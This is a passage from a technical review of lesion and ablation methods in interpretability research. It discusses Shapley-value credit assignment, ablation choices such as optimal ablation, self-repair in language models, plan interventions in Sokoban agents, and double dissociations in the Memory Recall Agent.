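The values add up to 19.9, the full amount that the two components bring together. Each component gets what it adds alone plus half of the interaction. For *n* components, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

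where *S* runs over every set of components that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of components in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score of an agent with only those components. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in *S* go in before *i*.

This division gives equal values to interchangeable components and zero to a component that never changes the score, and the values always add up to the components' total effect. By contrast, the main effects of Zhang and colleagues' three tools add up to 40.1 points, although the tools together add 40.75.

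But quite different agents can have the same Shapley values. Consider three agents for the coloured-square task, each with two parts, A and B:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts are necessary | 25 | 25 | 25 | 95 | +70 | 35 |
| The parts work independently | 25 | 60 | 60 | 95 | 0 | 35 |
| Either part is enough | 25 | 95 | 95 | 95 | −70 | 35 |

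Removing one part lowers the score by 70 points in the top row, 35 in the middle row and none in the bottom row. A researcher who reports only that each part has a value of 35 omits the information needed to predict the effect of a lesion.

The values also depend on how the experimenter divides the agent into components. In the agent where either part is enough, suppose A is the recurrent state and B is the external memory, each with a value of 35. If the experimenter instead counts the memory as two components, the store and the search, each useless without the other, there are six orders in which to add the components rather than two, even though the agent has not changed. The recurrent state completes a working system in four of these orders, and the store and the search do so in one each. The recurrent state's value therefore rises to about 47, while the store and the search get about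 12 each, so the memory's total falls by a third, to about 23.

Missing agents can affect the division of credit just as much. If we count the LSTM as a third component of the Memory Recall Agent, with the feedforward network as the version without it, there are eight combinations. Fortunato and colleagues ran seven and write that they did not have the capacity to run the eighth, a feedforward agent with CPC but no memory. If CPC alone would not have improved the feedforward agent, the Shapley values are about 36 for the LSTM, 14 for memory and 9 for CPC. If CPC would have helped so much that adding memory made no further difference, they are about 32, 9 and 18. The LSTM has by far the largest value in both cases, but the ranking of memory and CPC depends on how the missing agent would have performed.

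A Shapley value is a reasonable way to rank many components by a single number, but it is less useful for deciding what to do with a particular agent. Someone who wants to know whether the full Memory Recall Agent would still perform well without its memory needs the deficit of 15.3 points, because the average of 10.5 also includes results from an agent they don't plan to build.

### Networks with many parts

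Researchers first used these ideas on small networks and animal nervous systems. In 2003, *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* presented a method that finds the contributions of each part that best predict the effects of multiple lesions. On networks that controlled simulated agents, it predicted these effects much better than single lesions did. In 2004, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. This method computes Shapley values from a system's scores under many combinations of lesions.

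The main difficulty is the number of combinations, which is 2ⁿ for a system with *n* parts. Five parts need 32 configurations, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to a worm's ability to follow chemicals. They studied eight of the 16 pairs of neurons that sense them, which would have required 256 configurations. Other researchers had already tested 31 of these configurations using laser lesions, and Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained 65–80% of the variance in measurements held back from training. They argue that Shapley values can be more accurate than the individual predictions because errors tend to cancel in the average. This holds only if the predictions are not systematically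 wrong, for instance about combinations with more lesions than anyone had measured.

Kaufman and colleagues also extend the interaction to larger systems. They treat two parts as a single compound part, calculate its Shapley value, and subtract each part's Shapley value when the other is absent. In a two-part system, this reduces to the formula for memory and CPC.

Another way to save effort is to sample the possible orders at random. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this with a 19-neuron network that played the arcade game *Space Invaders*. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. They kept the weights fixed, so these were lesions of a trained agent. There were 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible combinations of damaged neurons, and they sampled 1,000 orders.

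In their single-lesion experiments, removing neuron 0 had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than any other single lesion. This is puzzling because removing the whole neuron also removes that connection. When active, neuron 0 makes the agent do nothing. An input from elsewhere excites it, and its self-connection keeps it quiet. If the experimenter cuts only the self-connection, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the agent freezes. If the experimenter also cuts the input, nothing excites neuron 0 and the agent plays normally again.

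If we simplify this to a score of 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing, the network scores 1 with both connections, 0 with only the input, 1 with only the self-connection and 1 with neither. The self-connection then has a Shapley value of +½, the input has −½, and the interaction is +1. Fakhar and Hilgetag's full analysis gave the same signs, and it shows which connections to look at far better than the single lesions did. But a high positive value could easily mislead someone into thinking that the network always needs the self-connection. The network needs it only while the input is present, and an engineer could delete both without any loss.

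Later versions of the method handle much larger networks. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) covers food-seeking agents with up to 100 neural elements. In *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, Dixit (2025) applied the method to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters.

All these studies of artificial networks damage networks that have already been trained. When components are removed before training, the number of combinations matters far more, because each one requires training an agent from scratch. The ten versions of the Memory Recall Agent, with 13 tasks and three seeds, already come to 390 training runs, and sampling 1,000 orders would be infeasible for almost any agent.

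### Credit in language-model agents

Many language-model agents consist of a trained model plus separate modules, which the experimenter can switch on and off without retraining. This makes factorial experiments much more practical.

*RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) tested all four combinations of two modules on 134 simulated household tasks. One module gave the agent rules about when actions are possible, for example that it must hold an object before heating it. The other retrieved notes from earlier tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, completed 35.8% of the tasks with neither module, 50.7% with rules and 59.7% with both. The notes added 9 percentage points when the agent had the rules, but without the rules they worsened performance on some types of task, probably because they recommended actions that were impossible in the current situation.

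The two modules were not fully separate, though. The agent had collected its notes while using the rules, and Yuan and colleagues gave the same notes to the version without rules. That version therefore still benefited from the rules indirectly, or suffered from notes that assumed them. Removing the rules completely would require an agent without rules to collect its own notes.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents CapaBench, a test that calculates Shapley values for four modules of a language-model agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. It replaces modules instead of removing them. All four modules start on a weak default model, Llama3-8B, and the experimenter substitutes the model under test in every possible combination of modules. This takes 2⁴ = 16 configurations per tested model. Nine tested models share the configuration where every module uses the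 default, so together they need 9 × 15 + 1 = 136 configurations for each set of tasks.

The order of substitution matters here too. The agent solved 21.6% of algebra problems with the default model in every module. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for planning alone lowered the score to 18.4%. Using it for planning and action raised the score to 63.2%, and using it for reasoning as well raised it to 78.0%. The division of credit also depends on the task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning accounted for 46 of the 60 points gained on operating-system tasks, while action accounted for 66 of the 80 points gained on theorem proving.

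These values measure how much better the tested model is than the default in each role, so they depend on the default. Yang and colleagues repeated one set of tasks with a different default, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and checked how often pairs of tested models kept the same ranking. The ranking stayed the same in 92% of pairs for reasoning but only 58% for reflection, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

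Yang and colleagues suggest using the values to choose which model should run each module. On online shopping, an agent mixed this way succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. On mathematics, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, less than the 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules. Adding the highest value for each module to the default agent's score would predict about 63% for shopping and 96% for mathematics, both much too high. Each value came from tests in which every module ran on either the tested model or the default, so it could not reflect how well one tested model's plans suit the way another carries them out.

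Testing even sixteen configurations can take a lot of compute when each one involves long tasks. *SkillShapley* (2026), which divides credit among the steps of an agent's written instructions, notes that most methods for estimating Shapley values assume that testing a combination takes fairly little compute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends factorial experiments where the budget allows, but argues that changing one factor at a time is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about a component. Changing one factor at a time is a reasonable way to check whether an advertised feature does anything in the agent as built, but it can't establish that a component is useless, because removing a component also causes no deficit when another can do the same job.

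Removing components one at a time and in pairs is a good compromise. For an agent with ten components, this requires testing 56 configurations, including the full agent (1 + 10 + 45), instead of all 1,024 possible combinations. It would reveal any two components that can each compensate for the other's loss, but not three components when any one of them is enough to maintain the behaviour.

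## What does damaging an already trained agent show?

When experimenters leave a part out before training, they don't have to put anything in its place. To disable a part of a trained agent, they have to replace its output with other numbers, because the weights that read that output are still there and will multiply whatever they receive. The choice of numbers can change the size of the deficit severalfold.

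### Zeros, averages, borrowed values and noise

Suppose the agent in the coloured-square task stores the first colour in four units, one for each colour. The unit for the colour it saw has the value 4 and the others are 0, so a red square gives (4, 0, 0, 0). An experimenter can disable these units in four common ways.

| Method | Example of what the rest of the network receives | What this amounts to |
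|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0, 0, 0) | No colour |
| Mean ablation: the average over many episodes | (1, 1, 1, 1) | A faint trace of all four colours |
| Resampling: the values from another episode | (0, 0, 4, 0) | A clear colour, usually the wrong one |
| Noise: random numbers added to the true values | (4.9, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8) | Red, but blurred |

The first three methods remove all information about the colour, because the values no longer depend on which square the agent saw. Adding noise removes only some of it, since the first number in the example is still by far the largest and the network could easily recover the colour. Noise strong enough to hide the colour would also produce values far from any that occurred in training.

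Besides deleting information about the colour, these methods put the network into a state that never occurred in training, because the agent never reached the last room with no colour in these units or with all four at once. Training has therefore not shaped its behaviour in these cases, and it may pick a square at random or stand still. Suppose that zeroing the units lowers its accuracy from 95% to 5%. An agent that had only forgotten the colour could still guess and score 25%, so forgetting accounts for at most 70 of the 90 points lost. At least 20 points come from the disruption caused by the unfamiliar state.

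Resampling supplies values that have occurred in the network before, but they may not fit with the rest of its computation. For instance, if the experimenter borrows values from a moment when the other agent was still picking apples, the units may signal "apple room" while the image shows the last room. It is safer to borrow values from the same stage of another episode, and to average only over that stage.

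### How much of a deficit is disruption?

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from damaging part of a network into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input, and only this harm shows what the damaged part contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or in a way that it never treated any training input.

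Their solution is to find the least harmful replacement. Let *g*(*a*) be the network's average loss when the part always outputs the constant *a*, with the intact network's own answers as the standard. Optimal ablation uses the constant *a*\* that makes *g*(*a*) as small as possible. Zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling in effect draws a constant at random for each input. If *A* is the replacement under any method that ignores the current input, then

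E[*g*(*A*)] ≥ *g*(*a*\*)

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. All these methods delete the same information, so any loss above *g*(*a*\*) must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave the apple to…". For the median component, the deficit under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Zero ablation thus made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did.

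The lesion method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared several methods with a more careful lesion that takes each component's value from the same sentence with different names, so that most of the information stays consistent. The ranking of components under zero ablation correlated with the ranking under this lesion at only 0.59, compared with about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

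Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since every possible value may convey something to the network. Its results also depend on the mix of test cases. If three-quarters of episodes began with a red square, the best constant would be "red", and an agent that relied entirely on these units would still score about 75%. That score is a fair measure of how well the agent could do without the information, but it may surprise someone who expected the agent to fail. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace computations inside language models, nevertheless includes optimal ablation as an option and searches for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

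Unlike GPT-2 in this test, an agent affects what it sees next, so one odd move can lead to an unfamiliar observation, which leads to a worse move. An experimenter can measure how much of a deficit comes from this by running the damaged network on observations recorded from the healthy agent and comparing the two networks' choices at each step. If the choices rarely differ but the damaged agent scores badly in live play, small errors are accumulating.

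### Silencing units

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, silenced units in agents that had learned three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balancing such a pole when it was already upright. The network that chose the actions had 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. Meyes and colleagues set between 5% and 90% of one layer to zero, in blocks of neighbouring units, and moved the block along by ten units for each new test.

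Larger lesions did more harm on average, but the effect depended heavily on the layer and the task. Silencing up to half of the first layer generally made no difference to balancing, while silencing 30% of the second nearly always had a strong negative effect. In the pendulum task, which has no cart, silencing a third of the second layer did little harm. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart.

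This evidence is weaker than the number of lesions suggests. The study describes one trained agent per task, and another training run might have distributed functions differently among the units. The lesions also overlap, with successive blocks of 120 units sharing 110, so 29 such blocks are far from 29 independent tests. Setting a whole block to zero may also put the network in a state that never occurred during training, even though each unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

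Some lesions raised the score. Meyes and colleagues suggest that certain units play competing roles, and that silencing one side helps. Lesioning either of two 20-unit blocks made the cart agent fail its swing-up task, although lesioning most other blocks of that size did little harm. After one of these two lesions, the activity of the surviving units tracked the agent's actions more closely than before. The damage may have spread through the network, but an agent that fails to swing up its pole also receives different inputs, which would change the activity of even an undamaged network.

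A control lesion of the same size helps to separate lost function from general disruption. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) used two such controls in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They had trained a network to track its own position, and some of its units came to resemble grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Whenever their agent reached a hidden goal, it stored the activity of these units. They fed this "goal code" to the LSTM that chose the agent's actions.

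They then silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. Over 100 episodes, the agent scored an average of 126.1 when the silenced units were the most grid-like, 152.5 when they were chosen at random, and 151.7 when they were units that responded to several patches of the arena without forming a grid. The reported effect size of 0.38 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of about 70 points between episodes, so the 26-point difference has a standard error of about 10. The grid-like units therefore seem to have mattered somewhat more than the others.

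Banino and colleagues had a good explanation for the small difference. They trained these agents with an incomplete goal code, because suddenly silencing units would otherwise probably have caused a catastrophic drop in performance. This training reduced the disruption by getting the agents used to missing units, but it also meant they could have learned to manage without them. An agent with ordinary training might rely more on its grid-like units.

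In another test, Banino and colleagues replaced the goal code with the code for a random location. The agent went straight there and circled the spot, although it contained no goal. Spoofing the code was informative here because disruption alone would probably not have sent the agent to the location that the false code specified.

### Cutting the signal between two modules

In *Brain-like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) damaged a connection instead of a set of units. Their agent has two recurrent modules named after brain areas. The "hippocampal" module predicts the next location and stores information about recent rewards, while the "prefrontal" module chooses actions. The two modules exchange messages only for a few steps after the agent receives a reward. An animal's hippocampus often replays recently visited places just after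 a reward, and the model's hippocampal module showed similar sequences.

The agent had to visit a checkpoint in a 5 × 5 grid before going to a goal. The experimenters then moved the checkpoint. They kept all the weights fixed, so the agent could adapt only through changes in its recurrent states.

Wang and colleagues replaced the messages between the agent's hippocampal and prefrontal modules with random noise, and in separate tests with zeros. The agent earned less when they replaced the messages from the hippocampal to the prefrontal module, but replacing those in the opposite direction did no harm. Noise and zeros are very different inputs, so getting the same result with both makes it less likely that a quirk of either explains it. However, the harmless direction is not a perfect control, because the hippocampal module may tolerate meaningless input better than the prefrontal module does.

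The agent did worse the more message steps Wang and colleagues replaced with noise. When they instead shuffled the order of the real messages, performance fell only slightly, so the prefrontal module can evidently cope with a sequence it has never received, as long as the individual messages are genuine. As with an external memory, a better test would be to swap in messages from an episode with the checkpoint in a different place.

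### Finding and changing a plan in Sokoban

Some recent experiments have looked for a plan, which is more abstract than a location. They use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents learn from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. Their three recurrent layers keep a separate list of numbers for every square of the grid.

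In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on these lists. For each square, one kind of probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes that looked like plans.

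To test whether the agent used these patterns, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes. The success rates, from 200 levels of each type, were as follows.

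| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons. Without this control, a reader might have attributed to the plan effects that any disturbance on the short route can produce. The gap between trained and random probes is still large in almost every comparison, but for boxes in layer 1 it is only 25 percentage points.

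These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar interventions on hard levels. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them that did not obviously make the level unsolvable. Changing the agent's own predicted direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. Yet the probe that reads this direction was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 72.3. So information can be easy to read from a network but have little influence on what the agent does.

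Taufeeque and colleagues also saw strong interventions make the agent act at random. They suspect that changing one square leaves contradictory information about the others, which makes the network malfunction. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they didn't need probes. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction.

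The lesion was unusually gentle. At each step, it set a channel's previous value to zero but let the network recompute the channel from the current observation and the intact channels. This removed what the channel had carried over from earlier steps but kept its activity close to its activity in training. Disabling the 59 path channels in this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Disabling 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels are therefore much more important for carrying a plan from one step to the next.

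The other 37 channels still matter. Eight of them represent the agent's next move, and Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different action about 99% of the time by changing these eight. The lesion did so little harm because the network recomputes its next move at every step, so these channels need to carry little information from one step to the next.

Lesions can also show how an agent forms its plan. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, one route normally suppresses the other within a few steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They found the same kind of suppressing connections in four other trained networks. It is less clear whether the agent truly searches, by comparing the value of rival plans. The 2024 study found no sign of such values, while the later one argues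 that activity in the path channels partly plays that role.

Plans and goals may not be so easy to find in other agents. An experimenter tried similar methods on a transformer agent with about five million weights, trained to play Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's next achievement well, but probes given only the raw observation did equally well, and adding the probes' patterns to the network did not make the agent pursue other goals. Changing its weights worked better. The experimenter trained a copy of the agent to do one thing, such as kill cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the copy. A small change can therefore redirect the agent, but those weights may not have held its goals before the extra training put the new goal there.

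### When later layers make up for the damage

Damaging one part of an agent can disrupt the others, which makes the damaged part look more important than it is. If other parts compensate for the damage, it looks less important than it is. This compensation can happen within a single forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output.

In language models, every layer adds its contribution to a running total, which later layers read and which finally determines the output. A layer's direct effect is what its own contribution adds to the score of the model's answer. If no later layer reacted to a lesion, the deficit would equal the direct effect. But later layers do react:

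deficit = direct effect − compensation by later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a language model with seven billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a certain player plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output for other prompts. In most layers, the deficit was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

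Two changes partly compensated for disabling an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that silences random units during training, so practice with missing units can't explain the result.

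Compensation can change which layer appears most important. If layer A has a direct effect of 10 and later layers restore 70% of it, disabling A has a net effect of 3. If layer B has a direct effect of 4 and nothing compensates for it, disabling B has a net effect of 4. A researcher who ranks the layers by the net effect of disabling them will put B first, although A contributes more than twice as much in the intact network.

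In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families compensate for the loss of much smaller parts, individual attention heads. The compensation was partial and erratic. A model could compensate well for losing a head on one word but not on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

Some of this repair requires no backup at all. Before producing its output, the model divides the running total by its overall size, *S*. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the score of the correct word is

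change = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% difference in scaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair they observed. Rescaling also depends on the type of lesion. On the words where one head contributed most, they found that zeroing it made the total smaller every time, while resampling did so 91% of the time. Zeroing a part can therefore exaggerate its importance through disruption and hide it through rescaling.

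Newer work suggests that some apparent repair is not a response to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open language models, layers routinely reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine between neighbouring contributions averages about −0.2, so the second cancels about a fifth of the first if the two are equally long. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

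If a later layer normally cancels part of an earlier layer's output, disabling the earlier layer also removes that cancellation. Suppose the earlier layer adds 10 points to an answer's score and the later one cancels 2. Disabling the earlier layer then lowers the score by 8. An experimenter who compares this drop with the direct effect of 10 will count the other 2 points as compensation, although they never reached the output of the intact model. In this case the lesion measures the layer's importance better than the direct effect does. The late layers that McGrath and colleagues saw lowering the leading answer's score may be cancelling earlier output in this way, whereas an attention layer that contributes more after a lesion looks like a real backup.

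These results come from language models, but agents have at least as many opportunities to compensate for damage. The Sokoban network runs its three layers three times before every move, so it can rebuild a missing value before acting. It also gets a new observation after each move, which helps explain how it could form a better plan once the interventions stopped.

### When the two kinds of lesion disagree

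After damage, a trained network can compensate only by using what it has already learned. A network trained without the part from the start can learn an entirely new solution, and it never comes to depend on that part's signals. The deficit after damage therefore reflects the lost function, the disruption to parts that relied on the missing signals, and any compensation by the rest of the network.

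Lesions made before and after training sometimes give consistent results. Wang and colleagues disabled messages in the trained replay agent, and also retrained the prefrontal module with one step of message exchange instead of several. When the checkpoint moved, the retrained agent took longer to find it, which fits with the harm from replacing message steps with noise in the trained agent. Banino and colleagues trained an agent without any goal code, and it did no better than a standard agent with no information from grid-like units. The agent evidently learned no good substitute for the code, so the modest deficits from silencing a quarter of it don't mean that the agent could do without the whole code.

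When they disagree, each pattern has at least two explanations.

| Damage after training | Removal before training | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large deficit | Small deficit | The agent relies on the part, but training can find another solution; or the damage mainly caused disruption |
| Small deficit | Large deficit | The part helped the agent to learn but is now idle; or another part of the finished agent stands in for it |

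In the first case, the experimenter can try a less disruptive replacement, such as the optimal constant, or keep the part disabled and train the damaged agent a little more. If the agent's score recovers after 1% of the original training time, the agent probably only had to get used to the altered signal. If recovery takes nearly as long as training a new agent, the damaged agent probably had to learn a new solution. Quick recovery is not conclusive, because some new solutions, such as the agent using its position to record the colour, may be easy to learn.

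In the second case, the experimenter can measure the part's direct effect on the agent's choices while holding everything downstream at its normal values. If the direct effect is large, something is probably compensating for the lesion. If it is close to zero, the part may be unused, or it may act through the later parts that were held fixed. Disabling the suspected backup as well can show whether it was compensating.

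## Does a selective deficit prove that a function sits in one component?

If a lesioned agent fails at everything, we learn little about the missing part, because the damage may have stopped the agent from seeing, moving or learning at all. A selective deficit is better evidence, because an agent that fails at one task but does well at another can evidently see, move and learn. The lesion must therefore have affected something that the failed task needs more than the other task does.

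A lesion may impair one task and spare another just because the impaired task is harder. If the lesion makes the whole network slightly worse, it could leave an easy task untouched and make a hard one impossible. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, therefore look for a double dissociation, in which lesion A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and lesion B impairs task 2 but not task 1. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) gives the classic example. Damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

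### A double dissociation in the Memory Recall Agent

The Memory Recall Agent has an LSTM, an external memory and a contrastive predictive loss (CPC). Its scores show a clear double dissociation on two tasks in which it looks at images on a screen and answers by turning its gaze.

In Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, each picture goes with a direction. The screen shows the direction when a picture first appears, and the agent has to remember it when the picture returns. In Change Detection, the agent sees two patterns with a delay between them and reports whether they differ. Fortunato and colleagues trained each version of the agent from scratch, with these results:

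| Agent | Visuomotor Mapping | Change Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Without memory | 30.8 | 48.4 |
| Without CPC | 50.0 | 26.2 |
| Without either | 33.4 | 26.4 |

Removing the memory reduces performance by 19 points on the mapping task and by less than one point on Change Detection. Removing CPC reduces performance on Change Detection by 23 points but does not reduce it on the mapping task. The standard errors of the two large deficits are below 0.3 points, although each average comes from only three seeds.

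The deficits are larger than they look, because an agent can score points on both tasks without remembering anything. A feedforward agent with no memory scored 25.9 on the mapping task, where the screen often shows the answer, and 26.4 on Change Detection, where it could guess. So only about 24 points on the mapping task depend on remembering, and the memory lesion removes four-fifths of them. The CPC lesion removes the agent's whole advantage over guessing on Change Detection.

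CPC makes little difference to performance on the mapping task, even when there is room for improvement. The task's maximum score of 50 could hide a small benefit from CPC, but Fortunato and colleagues also tested the trained agents on a longer version with new pictures and a maximum of 75. The full agent scored 74.3, the agent without CPC 72.3 and the agent without memory 35.5.

### What the pattern rules out

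Suppose that both tasks depended on a single quantity, *r*, such as the overall quality of the network, and that a higher *r* never lowered either score. On the mapping task, the agent without memory does worse than the agent without CPC, so

*r*(without memory) < *r*(without CPC)

On Change Detection it does better, so

*r*(without memory) > *r*(without CPC)

The mapping task can't be both harder and easier than the other task, so the scores must depend on at least two quantities, which the lesions affect differently. If only the memory lesion had been tested, the mapping task's greater difficulty could explain the result.

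The two tasks therefore draw on different components in this agent. The version with an LSTM needs the external memory but not CPC to learn the mapping task. It can learn Change Detection without the external memory, but it needs something that CPC provides.

The deficit on the mapping task doesn't prove that the memory performs the whole task, because the agent also needs its image network to recognise the picture and its LSTM to choose a direction. The mistake of locating a task in one component is easier to see in the other half of the dissociation, because CPC acts only during training and so can't be where Change Detection takes place.

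The memory can still be useful for Change Detection. An agent with a feedforward network, the memory and CPC scored 44.8 on this task. A feedforward network carries nothing from one step to the next, so the memory was evidently the only place inside the agent that could hold the first pattern. The LSTM agent has another way to hold it. Reconstruction can also help with the task. When it replaced CPC, the LSTM agent with memory averaged 39.1, though the runs varied a lot.

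### Does the rest of the system stay the same?

To learn about a normal brain from a damaged one, researchers have to make an assumption about the surviving parts. They usually assume that the undamaged components go on working as they did before, which Farah (1994) called "locality" in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. Locality would make sense if the mind consisted of modules that each processed their own information without interference from the others. Farah argued that it is probably not true in general, and that researchers should instead think of processing as graded, distributed and interactive.

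Farah reconsidered selective impairments in knowledge of living things, in moving visual attention away from something, and in consciously recognising faces. In all three cases, dropping the locality assumption led to a more plausible account of the normal mind.

Locality often fails in artificial networks too, as when later layers of a language model compensate for damage to an earlier one. It fails completely when a component is removed before training, because the agent then learns all its weights without that component. The Memory Recall Agent trained without memory probably stores the first pattern of Change Detection in its LSTM. The full agent may store it in the external memory, the LSTM or both, and we can't tell which from the near-zero deficit.

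Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, disagreed with Farah about which assumption was at fault. Locality is the assumption that the undamaged parts of a system work as they did before. It holds in a narrow sense for a damaged network with frozen weights, because each surviving unit still applies the same rule to its inputs. Modularity is the further claim that each part has its own separate job, and it can be false even if locality holds in this sense.

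In *More interactions on the interactive brain* (1997), Farah complained that critics had misread her claim that modularity does not always hold as a claim that it never does. Even the weaker claim is a problem for lesion studies, because it means a researcher can't assume that a new system is modular.

### Double dissociation without separate modules

In 1995, Plaut showed that a network could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words without having a module for either. The network learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning through feedforward connections and recurrent connections, which feed the network's activity back into it. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. The recurrent connections could therefore help more with concrete words, which depended less on the feedforward connections. Damaging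 the feedforward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damaging the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words.

The network used both its feedforward and its recurrent connections for abstract and concrete words, though to different degrees. The double dissociation revealed a real difference between the two sets of connections, but someone who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that one was a module for abstract words and the other a module for concrete words. The terms "feedforward" and "recurrent" describe what the connections do, which nobody could have inferred from the scores.

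The effects also varied between individual lesions, and random damage to the same set of connections could occasionally produce the opposite deficit. This is a serious problem for conclusions based on one or two patients, because the patients with the most striking deficits may be unusual.

Juola and Plunkett took this concern further in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. Their network had only one route and one mechanism but still showed apparent double dissociations, which they attributed to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose that 1,000 random lesions of equal size affect two tasks equally on average, and that the difference between the scores follows a normal distribution. About 23 lesions will then impair the first task more than the second by over two standard deviations, and about 23 will do the reverse, so a researcher who picks one case from each tail will have a double dissociation.

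This is consistent with the argument about a single quantity *r*, because a network with one mechanism can still have thousands of connections, and a single number can't describe all the ways to damage them. But it shows that "more than one quantity" is a much weaker conclusion than "more than one module".

The Memory Recall Agent's double dissociation is unlikely to be due to chance, since the two large deficits are dozens of times their standard errors. Selection is a greater concern, because these are two tasks out of 13. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* argues that strong dissociations are rare and overrated, and that researchers should consider all the effects of a lesion instead of a few striking ones.

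The split is less clear on the agent's other tasks. In Continuous Recognition, the agent must report whether it has already seen an image. Removing the memory lowered its score from 49.9 to 26.3, and removing CPC lowered it to 42.2 (standard error 6.9). In a version of Spot the Difference where the agent always sees the blocks it must compare, neither lesion made much difference (0.96 for the full agent, 0.91 without memory and 0.97 without CPC). Tasks therefore seem to depend on the components to different degrees, rather than dividing into memory tasks and CPC tasks.

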